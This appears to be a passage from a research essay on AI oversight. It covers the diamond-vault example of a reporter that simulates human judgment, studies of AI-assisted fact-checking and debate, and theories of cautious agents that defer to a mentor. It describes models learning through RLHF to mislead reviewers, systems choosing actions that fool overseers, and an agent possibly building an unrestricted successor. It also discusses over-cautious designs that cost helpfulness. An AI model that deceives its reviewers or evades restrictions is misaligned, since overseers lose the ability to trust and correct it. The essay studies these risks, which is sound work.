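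- The direct translator converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports whether they lie inside the vault.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video, and reports that.

If the diamond visibly leaves through the door, the translator and the simulator both report that it's gone. If a perfect fake has replaced it, the translator still reports that it's gone, but the simulator reports that it's there, because a person watching would believe so.

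Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that if people make even one mistake in the training labels, training will favor the simulator, which copies the mistake. They mostly set such mistakes aside, because they think there is a problem even with perfect labels. The simulator and the honest reporter then fit the labels equally well, and it isn't obvious which one training would find. They want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method if they can describe a consistent situation where it fails. They show only that training could produce the simulator, and they find it plausible at first sight that training on easy cases would produce an honest reporter.

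### Why one query is enough

Selecting questions by model disagreement would make a reviewer's mistakes take effect much sooner. This follows from how the two reporters are defined and is not an experimental result. Let t(x) be the true answer to a question x, and r(x) the reviewer's answer. Suppose the translator always answers t(x), the simulator always answers r(x), and the learner considers no other hypotheses.

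1. The two reporters agree wherever the reviewer is right.
2. Their disagreement region is therefore {x : t(x) ≠ r(x)}, which is exactly the set of the reviewer's errors.
3. A learner that selects by disagreement picks its query from this set.
4. The reviewer answers r(x), which matches the simulator and contradicts the translator.
5. A learner that eliminates contradicted hypotheses discards the translator after one query.

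If the reviewer is wrong about 2% of the pool, a learner that picks queries at random needs 50 labels on average to reach a mistake (1/0.02). It has a 67% chance of collecting 20 labels without a mistaken one ruling out the translator. A learner that picks queries by comparing the models' predictions and finding where they disagree reaches a mistake with its first label, even though nobody knows that the reviewer is wrong there.

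The query would look like a good one to ask. If both reporters are certain of their opposing answers, it has the highest possible BALD score, one bit. It also seems easy to the reviewer, who can see a diamond on the screen.

A learner that adjusts its odds instead of eliminating hypotheses would reach the same result slightly later. If it assumes reviewers are right 90% of the time, its odds are 729 to 1 for the simulator after three queries. Agnostic methods would also choose the simulator, because it matches the reviewer's labels perfectly.

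Random queries would also eliminate the translator eventually, so selection changes only how soon it happens. That can still matter, because a project that stopped after 20 random labels would probably have both reporters left and could then choose between them using something other than the labels. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several such tiebreakers. One is to prefer the simpler reporter, since the simulator has to model how a person reasons about the whole scene. They object that in a large enough predictor, translating the internal variables could be more complicated than modeling a person.

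Assuming that the translator is always right also makes it look better than it is. A translator reports the predictor's conclusions, which can be wrong. When the predictor is wrong and the reviewer is right, the reviewer's correct answer counts against the translator too. If the simulator copies the reviewer perfectly, none of that reviewer's answers can count in the translator's favor.

### An imperfect simulator and a larger committee

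Copying a person perfectly is hard. Suppose the simulator reproduces all the reviewer's mistakes but mispredicts the reviewer on another 3% of the pool, where the reviewer and the translator are both right. The disagreement region is now 5% of the pool, and the reviewer's answers match the translator's on three-fifths of it. A learner that samples this region at random and keeps the reporter with more matches will end up with the translator. More generally, the learner will end up with the simulator only if the simulator predicts the reviewer's answers more often than those answers are correct.

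A learner that eliminates a hypothesis after one answer would still discard the translator two times in five. More data on how people answer could also improve a simulator without changing the reviewer's limits.

Adding other hypotheses delays the translator's elimination only briefly. Suppose a third reporter answers according to whether the vault door is shut, and is therefore wrong on a separate 20% of the pool, where the other two are right. If the learner picks at random from the disagreement region, its first query has a ten in eleven chance of coming from that 20%. In that case, the reviewer answers correctly, which eliminates the door reporter. If the simulator is perfect, the remaining two reporters disagree only where the reviewer is wrong, so the second query eliminates the translator.

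### When the reviewer can decline

The translator is not eliminated if the reviewer answers "I cannot tell" in every case they would otherwise get wrong, as long as the learner treats this answer as a missing label. If it counts as a label like any other, a simulator that predicts what the reviewer will say can predict "I cannot tell" as well, and it again fits the labels better than the translator does.

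Reviewers can't be relied on to abstain in all these cases, because a good fake gives them no reason to doubt what they see. Suppose they decline in 90% of the cases they would have got wrong. The remaining errors make up 0.2% of the pool, so random selection takes 500 queries on average to reach one. Disagreement-based selection takes ten, because nine out of ten of its queries get no label. Abstention makes both methods ten times slower to eliminate the translator, but disagreement-based selection is still 50 times faster than random selection.

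The people running the project could at least treat the abstentions as a warning. If the reviewer declines 1.8% of random queries but 90% of selected ones, the selected queries are clearly too hard for the reviewer.

### Checking the facts later

A later check of the facts can reverse the result. Suppose someone opens the vault the next day and finds a fake. The learner now has a correct label for an input on which the reporters disagree, and that label contradicts the simulator. One inspection is enough if the learner chooses the case, but it would take 50 on average if cases were chosen at random. So disagreement helps identify which cases are worth inspecting, even though it is a bad guide to what to ask this reviewer.

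The inspection can't help a learner that permanently discarded the translator the day before, but a learner that only adjusted its odds can recover. If the reviewer's answer moved the odds to 9 to 1 for the simulator, and the learner trusts inspections to be right 99.9% of the time, the inspection moves them to 111 to 1 for the translator.

But an inspector can also be fooled. Christiano, Cotra and Xu show how the problem recurs with better-informed labelers. In one strategy, a person operates the vault, tries to fool a colleague who is watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that people could find. The operator exploits number 9, while the colleague thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees no sign of them. The operator's label is correct, and it shows that a reporter that copies the colleague is wrong.

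It doesn't rule out a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could with human knowledge and checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter gets the operator's cases right and would fail only if the AI system exploited something people don't understand, such as an unfamiliar physical effect that corrupts the camera's memory. Similarly, a reporter that predicts what the inspector will find is wrong only where the inspector would be fooled, and disagreement would select those cases next.

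Some outcomes also come too late to help. In another of the report's examples, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and people learn of the theft only when the screen rips. If the system has meanwhile been choosing plans by their appearance, the check will reveal a loss that has already happened.

### Answers a program can check

In mathematics, a program can do much of the reviewer's work. Claude and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in November 2026. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. *AI #196*, an issue of thezvi's newsletter, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

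At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 working years to read the longer version and about five weeks for the shorter one. A tired reader could miss an error in either. If one hypothesis predicted whether such a proof was valid and another predicted whether a human reader would accept it, running the checker would show which was right.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about, but the statement is much shorter. No such program exists for "the diamond is in the vault", because that claim is about a physical object, not about what follows from definitions.

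Much of the recent progress in AI has been on work that programs can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It notes that automatic checking makes these fields natural targets for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by how long people take to finish it. Its original results showed that the length of task the leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR added tasks that would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from the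 update that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A reviewer with an hour can't repeat a task that takes a skilled person much longer, so they must rely on an automatic check or on how good the result looks.

Models are weaker where the work calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because METR's staff judged the designs, one too good for them to appreciate would also have failed, but that seems unlikely to explain all the failures.

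For now, on many of the tasks where models are furthest ahead of reviewers, a program can check the work instead of the reviewer. The elimination argument matters most for work that has no such check and is too long or difficult for a person to judge. A large piece of software can pass all its tests and still contain a weakness that the reviewer would also miss.

### Help with checking facts

Without a later check, the remaining option is to make the reviewer right more often. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by its Gemini models. Paid online workers, who could research on the web, judged whether each sentence was accurate. A model with a search engine did the same task, and the researchers compared both sets of judgments with labels from high-quality raters.

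The model was right 87.7% of the time and individual workers 75.1%. Taking the majority answer of several workers raised their accuracy to 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences the model was least confident about, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' majority answers for those 280 sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

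Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of AI help on the same 280 sentences. In this round, individual workers were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw the model's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its verdict. None of the other kinds of help made a significant difference overall.

Splitting the sentences by whether the model was right makes the reason clearer. Quotations raised the workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right, and made no significant difference where it was wrong (61.5% without them and 64.0% with them). Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the model was right, but significantly lowered it where the model was wrong. Showing the case for both verdicts, as in a short debate, neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because the workers ignored it.

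When more workers judged each sentence, the majority answer of those who saw the quotations was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individual workers without help were right on 82.7% of the full set. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing workers the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

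The system also leaves many errors unreviewed. By these figures, the model was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, of which about 111 were among the 280 that people reviewed. People didn't review the other 125 or so because the model was more confident about them, so its wrong answers remained.

### Help that spreads the model's mistakes

A larger study found that help can make people worse in the cases where a model most needs correcting. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some asked whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and others asked whether a model was being deceptive. The researchers chose sets of questions on which models did badly, so the accuracy figures don't apply to ordinary work.

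One kind of help used Anthropic's Sonnet to suggest up to three answers with short reasons, in random order. The other used Google's Gemini to split each question into smaller ones and fill in those it was confident about. The table gives the accuracy of the most common answer among three people:

| Questions | No help | Suggested answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
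| Those Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Those Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because people improved by 7 to 12 points on the questions that the models got right but did worse on the others. The share of all questions that people got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% without help to about 7% with Sonnet's suggestions.

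Offering several answers didn't prevent this. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who chose a suggestion picked the right one only 11% of the time on the questions about lying and 16% on a set about human values. Gemini's method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on one set of questions it filled in 96% of the parts itself.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between groups don't establish that the help caused the differences. The models they tested for accuracy also differed from the assistants on two of the sets, where the assistants lacked web search.

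A system could ignore the help and choose between a person's answer and a model's. Choosing the correct answer whenever either gave one would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But when the researchers tried 260 combinations of question set, people, model and confidence measure, the best selection rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below always using the more accurate source. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) likewise found a gain of only 0.4 points over the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of its questions, so there was little room to improve.

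### Debates and single advisers

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. This should help if recognizing a flaw that someone points out is easier than finding it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested this with questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. It recorded people's answers before and after the debate, to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related topics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the statistical test gave no evidence that this smaller gain was real.

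People were still wrong on more than 40% of the questions after the debate. By the elimination argument, a hypothesis that copied their post-debate answers would be wrong on all of those questions too.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single AI adviser on claims about COVID-19. Among people whose views matched the scientific consensus, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. Their accuracy fell most, from 65.5% to 52.6%, when the adviser argued against what they already believed.

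Debate has an advantage partly because it is compared with a harsh baseline, an adviser assigned to argue for a wrong answer. People who consult a good model normally let it give the answer it thinks is right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used this more realistic baseline in two studies with human judges, and none of the kinds of help it tested did better overall than the baseline. The researchers knew of no public test in which a scalable oversight method with human judges beat simply asking a modern frontier model.

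Written critiques have shown a similar limit. Jain and colleagues write that CriticGPT, a 2024 model that criticizes other models' work, outperformed individual people, but a person working with it did no better than the model alone.

### Models that learn what reviewers accept

A reviewer's errors can change, because the system under review can learn to cause them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied models trained for human approval, using a reward model built from people's comparisons. Training increased people's approval of the models' answers but didn't necessarily make the answers more correct. People became more likely to accept wrong answers and wrong programs, and on the question-answering task they marked more wrong arguments as correct with full confidence.

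The study also trained models on a reward for being correct. When those models were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding approval, rather than longer training or more fluent writing alone, made the wrong answers persuasive.

The vault has the same problem. If the learner keeps the human simulator, the system will search for actions after which the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Actions that fool people pass this test as easily as actions that protect the diamond. The search for queries can lead to the reviewer's errors because the learner's hypotheses disagree there, and the search for actions can lead to them because actions that fool the reviewer score well.

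### Choosing queries after the help

Help that makes reviewers more accurate on average may not make them more accurate on the queries that disagreement selects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI assistant raises the reviewer's accuracy on a random sample from 90% to 98%. The human simulator can learn to predict the reviewer with the assistant as easily as without it, so it now gives wrong answers on exactly the 2% of the pool that the reviewer still gets wrong. Disagreement selects those queries, so the reviewer's accuracy on the selected queries is still zero.

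With the improvement, the damage from random queries takes 50 labels on average instead of 10, but with disagreement-based selection it still takes one. The models no longer disagree on the cases that the assistant fixed, so the learner doesn't query them.

We can work through a less extreme case using accuracy measured by Shi and colleagues. Suppose one hypothesis gives the right answer to every question and another gives Sonnet's answer. Only the 34.7% of questions that Sonnet got wrong can separate them. People who saw Sonnet's suggestions were right on 61.7% of all questions but on only 20.6% of the ones Sonnet got wrong. People without help were right on 36.7% of those. Some wrong answers differed from Sonnet's and would have counted against both hypotheses.

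The fact-checking results are more encouraging. The 280 sentences were hard, selected because the model was unsure about them, and the quotations helped workers judge them. Where the model was wrong, individual workers were right more than 60% of the time, with or without the quotations. If their errors were random, a majority vote could recover many of the right answers. Real reviewers like these are much more accurate than the one in the elimination argument, who is wrong about every query the learner selects.

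Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that even an honest assistant might leave some errors in place, because it has to find explanations that people can follow, while a predictor only has to be accurate. In their example, a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train than a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If developers don't have enough computation to train the explaining model, the predictor will use facts that nobody can explain to the reviewer, and the translator and the simulator will disagree wherever those facts matter.

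Reviewers also need more help as the system they oversee grows stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Engels and colleagues that tested oversight methods in four games, including one about finding hidden flaws in code. Debate did best when the gap in ability between overseer and system was held constant, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

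## What should a system do with a question nobody can answer?

If no specialist or AI assistant can help a reviewer answer a query, the system has to do without a reliable label. It can still treat disagreement between its hypotheses as a warning and either alert someone or avoid actions that would be harmful under one of them.

### An alarm for ambiguous inputs

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls the detection of such cases inductive ambiguity identification. It retells a parable similar to the cows and camels. A US Army network is supposed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but it learns to measure brightness because its pictures show Soviet tanks only on sunny days and American tanks only on cloudy ones. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that can detect that it has no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask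 the user about them.

One method is KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". The learner keeps every hypothesis that has fitted the labels well and classifies an input only if all of them agree. Otherwise it outputs "ambiguous", and a person supplies the label. If the labels are always correct, each one eliminates at least one hypothesis, so 20 hypotheses can lead to at most 19 requests for a label. The learner never misclassifies an input, provided that one of the 20 is right. If all 20 make the same mistake on an input, the learner misclassifies it without asking for a label.

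Taylor and colleagues assume that the person can give the correct label. Taylor defines the probability that a picture shows a cat as the probability that a person will label it a cat in a later MIRI talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017). Under that definition, people's shared mistakes count as correct, and a learner can satisfy the guarantee by predicting the reviewer's label, as the human simulator does.

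The limit on alarms disappears if nobody can answer. Suppose a system handles 10,000 inputs a day and its hypotheses disagree on 2% of them. It raises 200 alarms on the first day and, without labels to eliminate hypotheses, about 200 every day after that. The alarms can still be useful, because operators can keep the system from acting on those inputs. The talk suggests that people could intervene in this way where the classifier is likely to be wrong.

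### Extending a concept to new situations

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, expects less of the person. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he discusses "model splintering", in which the concepts behind a model stop working as the world changes. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, defines concept extrapolation as taking a concept or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one.

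A system might use smiles as a sign of happiness until it finds a way to produce smiles without happiness. In *reward splintering for ai design*, Armstrong argues that the system should then aim for the feeling of happiness rather than smiles. It would decide such cases using people's preferences about how to extend their own values, such as a preference for consistency or simplicity. The system would check with people at first but continue alone once they could no longer guide it.

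Sometimes these preferences don't settle the question either. *Beyond the human training distribution* imagines an AI chief executive whose company makes teddies grown from human brain tissue. Armstrong writes that he could decide for or against this, depending on the circumstances. If asked for a label, he would give one, but it wouldn't reflect a settled view.

For cases like this, Armstrong suggests accepting several extensions of a value and using a conservative mix of them. One possible mix adds the logarithms of the scores. Suppose a system has ten units of effort to divide between producing smiles and producing happiness, and one hypothesis counts only smiles while the other counts only happiness. If a is the effort spent on smiles, the sum log(a) + log(10 − a) is highest when a is 5, so the system splits its effort equally. If smiles are worthless, it wastes half its effort rather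 than all of it.

### Choosing the best worst case

A stricter rule scores every action under every surviving hypothesis and takes the action whose lowest score is highest:

chosen action = the a that maximizes min over h of S(a, h),

where S(a, h) is the score of action a under hypothesis h. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that looks for ways to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators might approve of renting computers but not of building huge numbers of robotic laboratories that damage the environment. With invented scores, the choice might look like this:

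| Action | Only the cure matters | The environment matters too | Any use of outside resources is a disaster | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build laboratories | 10 | −20 | −100 | −100 |
| Rent computers | 6 | 5 | −100 | −100 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only the first two hypotheses, the worst scores are −20, 5 and 0, so the system rents computers. Renting is useful under both hypotheses, so the system doesn't need to learn which is right. Adding the third hypothesis makes "do nothing" the best choice, however unlikely that hypothesis is.

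Weighting the scores by probability prevents this but creates a different risk. If the three hypotheses have probabilities of 89.9%, 10% and 0.1%, the average score is 6.9 for the laboratories and 5.8 for the computers. The system then builds the laboratories, despite a 10% chance that this does serious damage.

A compromise is to ignore the least likely hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, rank an agent's models of the world by probability and keep the most likely ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. In the table, a β of 95% keeps the first two hypotheses, and the system rents computers. A β of 99.95% also keeps the third, and the system does nothing. The designer has to choose β without knowing whether the extreme hypothesis is absurd or a correct warning.

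### Asking what to do

When every action looks bad, Cohen and Hutter's agent can hand the decision to a mentor instead of stopping. The mentor might be a person or a program known to be safe. Rewards in their model run from 0 to 1, and the agent defers whenever even its best action has a worst-case value of 0. It may also defer when it estimates that the mentor would do much better.

The mentor only has to choose an action, which can be much easier than supplying a label. A doctor who can't tell whether an X-ray shows a small collapsed lung can still keep the patient under observation. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognize that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry it out.

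They prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened before. For any such event, the agent has a hypothesis that matches the true world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No past observation can refute this hypothesis, because the event hasn't happened yet. If β is high enough to keep it, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

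1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the agent's initial belief in that hypothesis. If w is 1%, a β of 99.99% gives a guarantee of 99%, while a β of 99% gives no guarantee at all. Nobody has to define the event in advance, though the agent's models must be able to compute whether it has occurred. The full method takes too much computation for realistic problems.

The safety result prevents a catastrophe only if the mentor doesn't cause it after taking over. If the mentor does, the theorem still holds, because it covers only events that the agent would be the first to cause. But it no longer stops the agent from repeating the catastrophe, which now has a precedent. The performance guarantee also becomes less useful, since matching a poor mentor is a low standard.

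*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design. True rewards again lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also thinks it could receive a large negative reward, −L. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor when its predicted value falls to −1 or below. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger the handover.

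With a large enough L, the agent never causes a given simple event before a mentor does. An event is simple if a short program can detect it, and each extra bit of program length doubles the L required. A larger L also gives some protection after a mentor's mistake. By the paper's formula, if L is 100 times the minimum for an event, the agent can't cause any of the event's first nine occurrences. That protection ends if a mentor makes the same mistake nine times.

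The mentor needs to know only one safe action, which might be to shut the agent down. But the agent's earlier actions may have left the mentor with no safe action. Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers still need to study how feasible it is for mentors to avoid disasters when taking over after other policies have acted. They also warn that the agent might create a successor without these restrictions, and that the mentor might be unable to stop it.

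### As safe as the mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) compares an agent with the mentor it can ask for help. Each action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable mistake, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities. If each of 1,000 actions is 99.9% safe, that chance is 37%. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

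Asking for help provably isn't enough in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections whose correct actions are unrelated, so the agent has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked.

Two further assumptions make success possible. The mentor's policy must belong to a family that a learner could master if mistakes weren't catastrophic. The mentor's actions must also carry over to similar inputs, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the learner faces input x but takes the mentor's action for another input x′, the probability of safety can change by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

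The agent learns to predict the mentor's action. It asks for help when an input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the predicted action. Both its regret and its rate of asking approach zero as the number of steps grows, but this can be slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound on its rate of asking over a million steps is 10% if each input is described by one number and 72% if it is described by ten. The actual rate could be lower.

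The mentor can be imperfect, but the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. Suppose a mentor is almost perfectly safe on familiar inputs but only 90% safe on unfamiliar ones. After 20 unfamiliar inputs, the mentor has about a 12% chance of having avoided catastrophe. An agent with almost no regret will do about as badly, so the theorem holds but offers no real protection. The agent never observes the probabilities of safety, so it can't discover that the mentor's advice is poor, and it will reuse that advice on similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to use the system.

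*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning high rewards. The agent can't start over, and one bad action can leave it with low rewards forever. Under similar assumptions, the average amount by which its reward falls short of the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. The agent is again compared with the mentor, so it may earn equally low rewards if the mentor makes irreversible mistakes.

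Plaut and colleagues contrast this with an earlier result by Kosoy for a finite number of situations. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward with an imperfect mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. This is a stronger guarantee than matching the mentor, but it doesn't apply if the mentor takes an unsafe action in an unfamiliar situation.

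The agent also has to recognize what is unfamiliar. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped just above 3 millimeters, an agent that judged similarity only by size might treat the larger spot as familiar and not ask about it. The theory assumes that the agent has a suitable measure of similarity, which could be hard to get when nobody understands the new risk.

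### What caution costs

The main argument for caution is that a bad label can do permanent damage. In the vault example, a cautious system would reject a plan if either reporter reported the diamond missing afterward. It wouldn't need the reviewer to settle the disagreement, so the reviewer's mistake couldn't eliminate the direct translator. The system would also reject some good plans, because either reporter could wrongly report the diamond missing.

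Some evidence suggests that caution reduces performance. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which always planning for the worst case did more harm than good. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compared ways of training language models that use tools. Safer models were consistently less helpful, and safety scores accounted for 77% of the variation in helpfulness scores. Training for both goals together only produced a different compromise. The comparison covers safety training in general, so it doesn't isolate how responding to disagreement affects performance.

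The same study suggests that some of this loss is avoidable. A model that gathered information and then offered the user clear options, without acting, usually got a perfect score for safety and a high one for helpfulness. Some models in the training data did well on both, but training on that data didn't produce a model that did.

In theory, a cautious agent can outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the reward is 1 for choosing heads and ½ for choosing tails, and the mentor picks between them at random with equal probability. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. But the mentor already takes both actions in this example. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent can't distinguish good new events from bad ones, so it may never achieve anything that requires more skill than its mentors have.

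Frequent alarms may also lead people to stop paying attention. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue when staff stop responding to monitors that sound too often. At a minute each, the 200 daily alarms in the earlier example would take more than three hours to review. If one alarm in 1,000 signaled real danger, the operator would see a serious one about every five days. The mentor theories don't address this. Plaut and colleagues model the mentor as a fixed policy, so the quality of its answers doesn't decline as it answers more questions.

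Their agents ask less often over time because the mentor's actions resolve their uncertainty. A system that gets only "I cannot tell" needs another way to ask less often. It could group inputs on which the same hypotheses disagree, send one message about each group, and avoid risky actions on those inputs until someone responds. Like the multiple-choice tool in Barnaby's study, the message could ask what the user wants instead of asking for a label. A LessWrong page on *inductive ambiguity* notes that a person shown the tank pictures might respond, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?" An officer who couldn't identify the tank in a blurred photograph could still reply that the classifier should sort by type of tank and not by weather.
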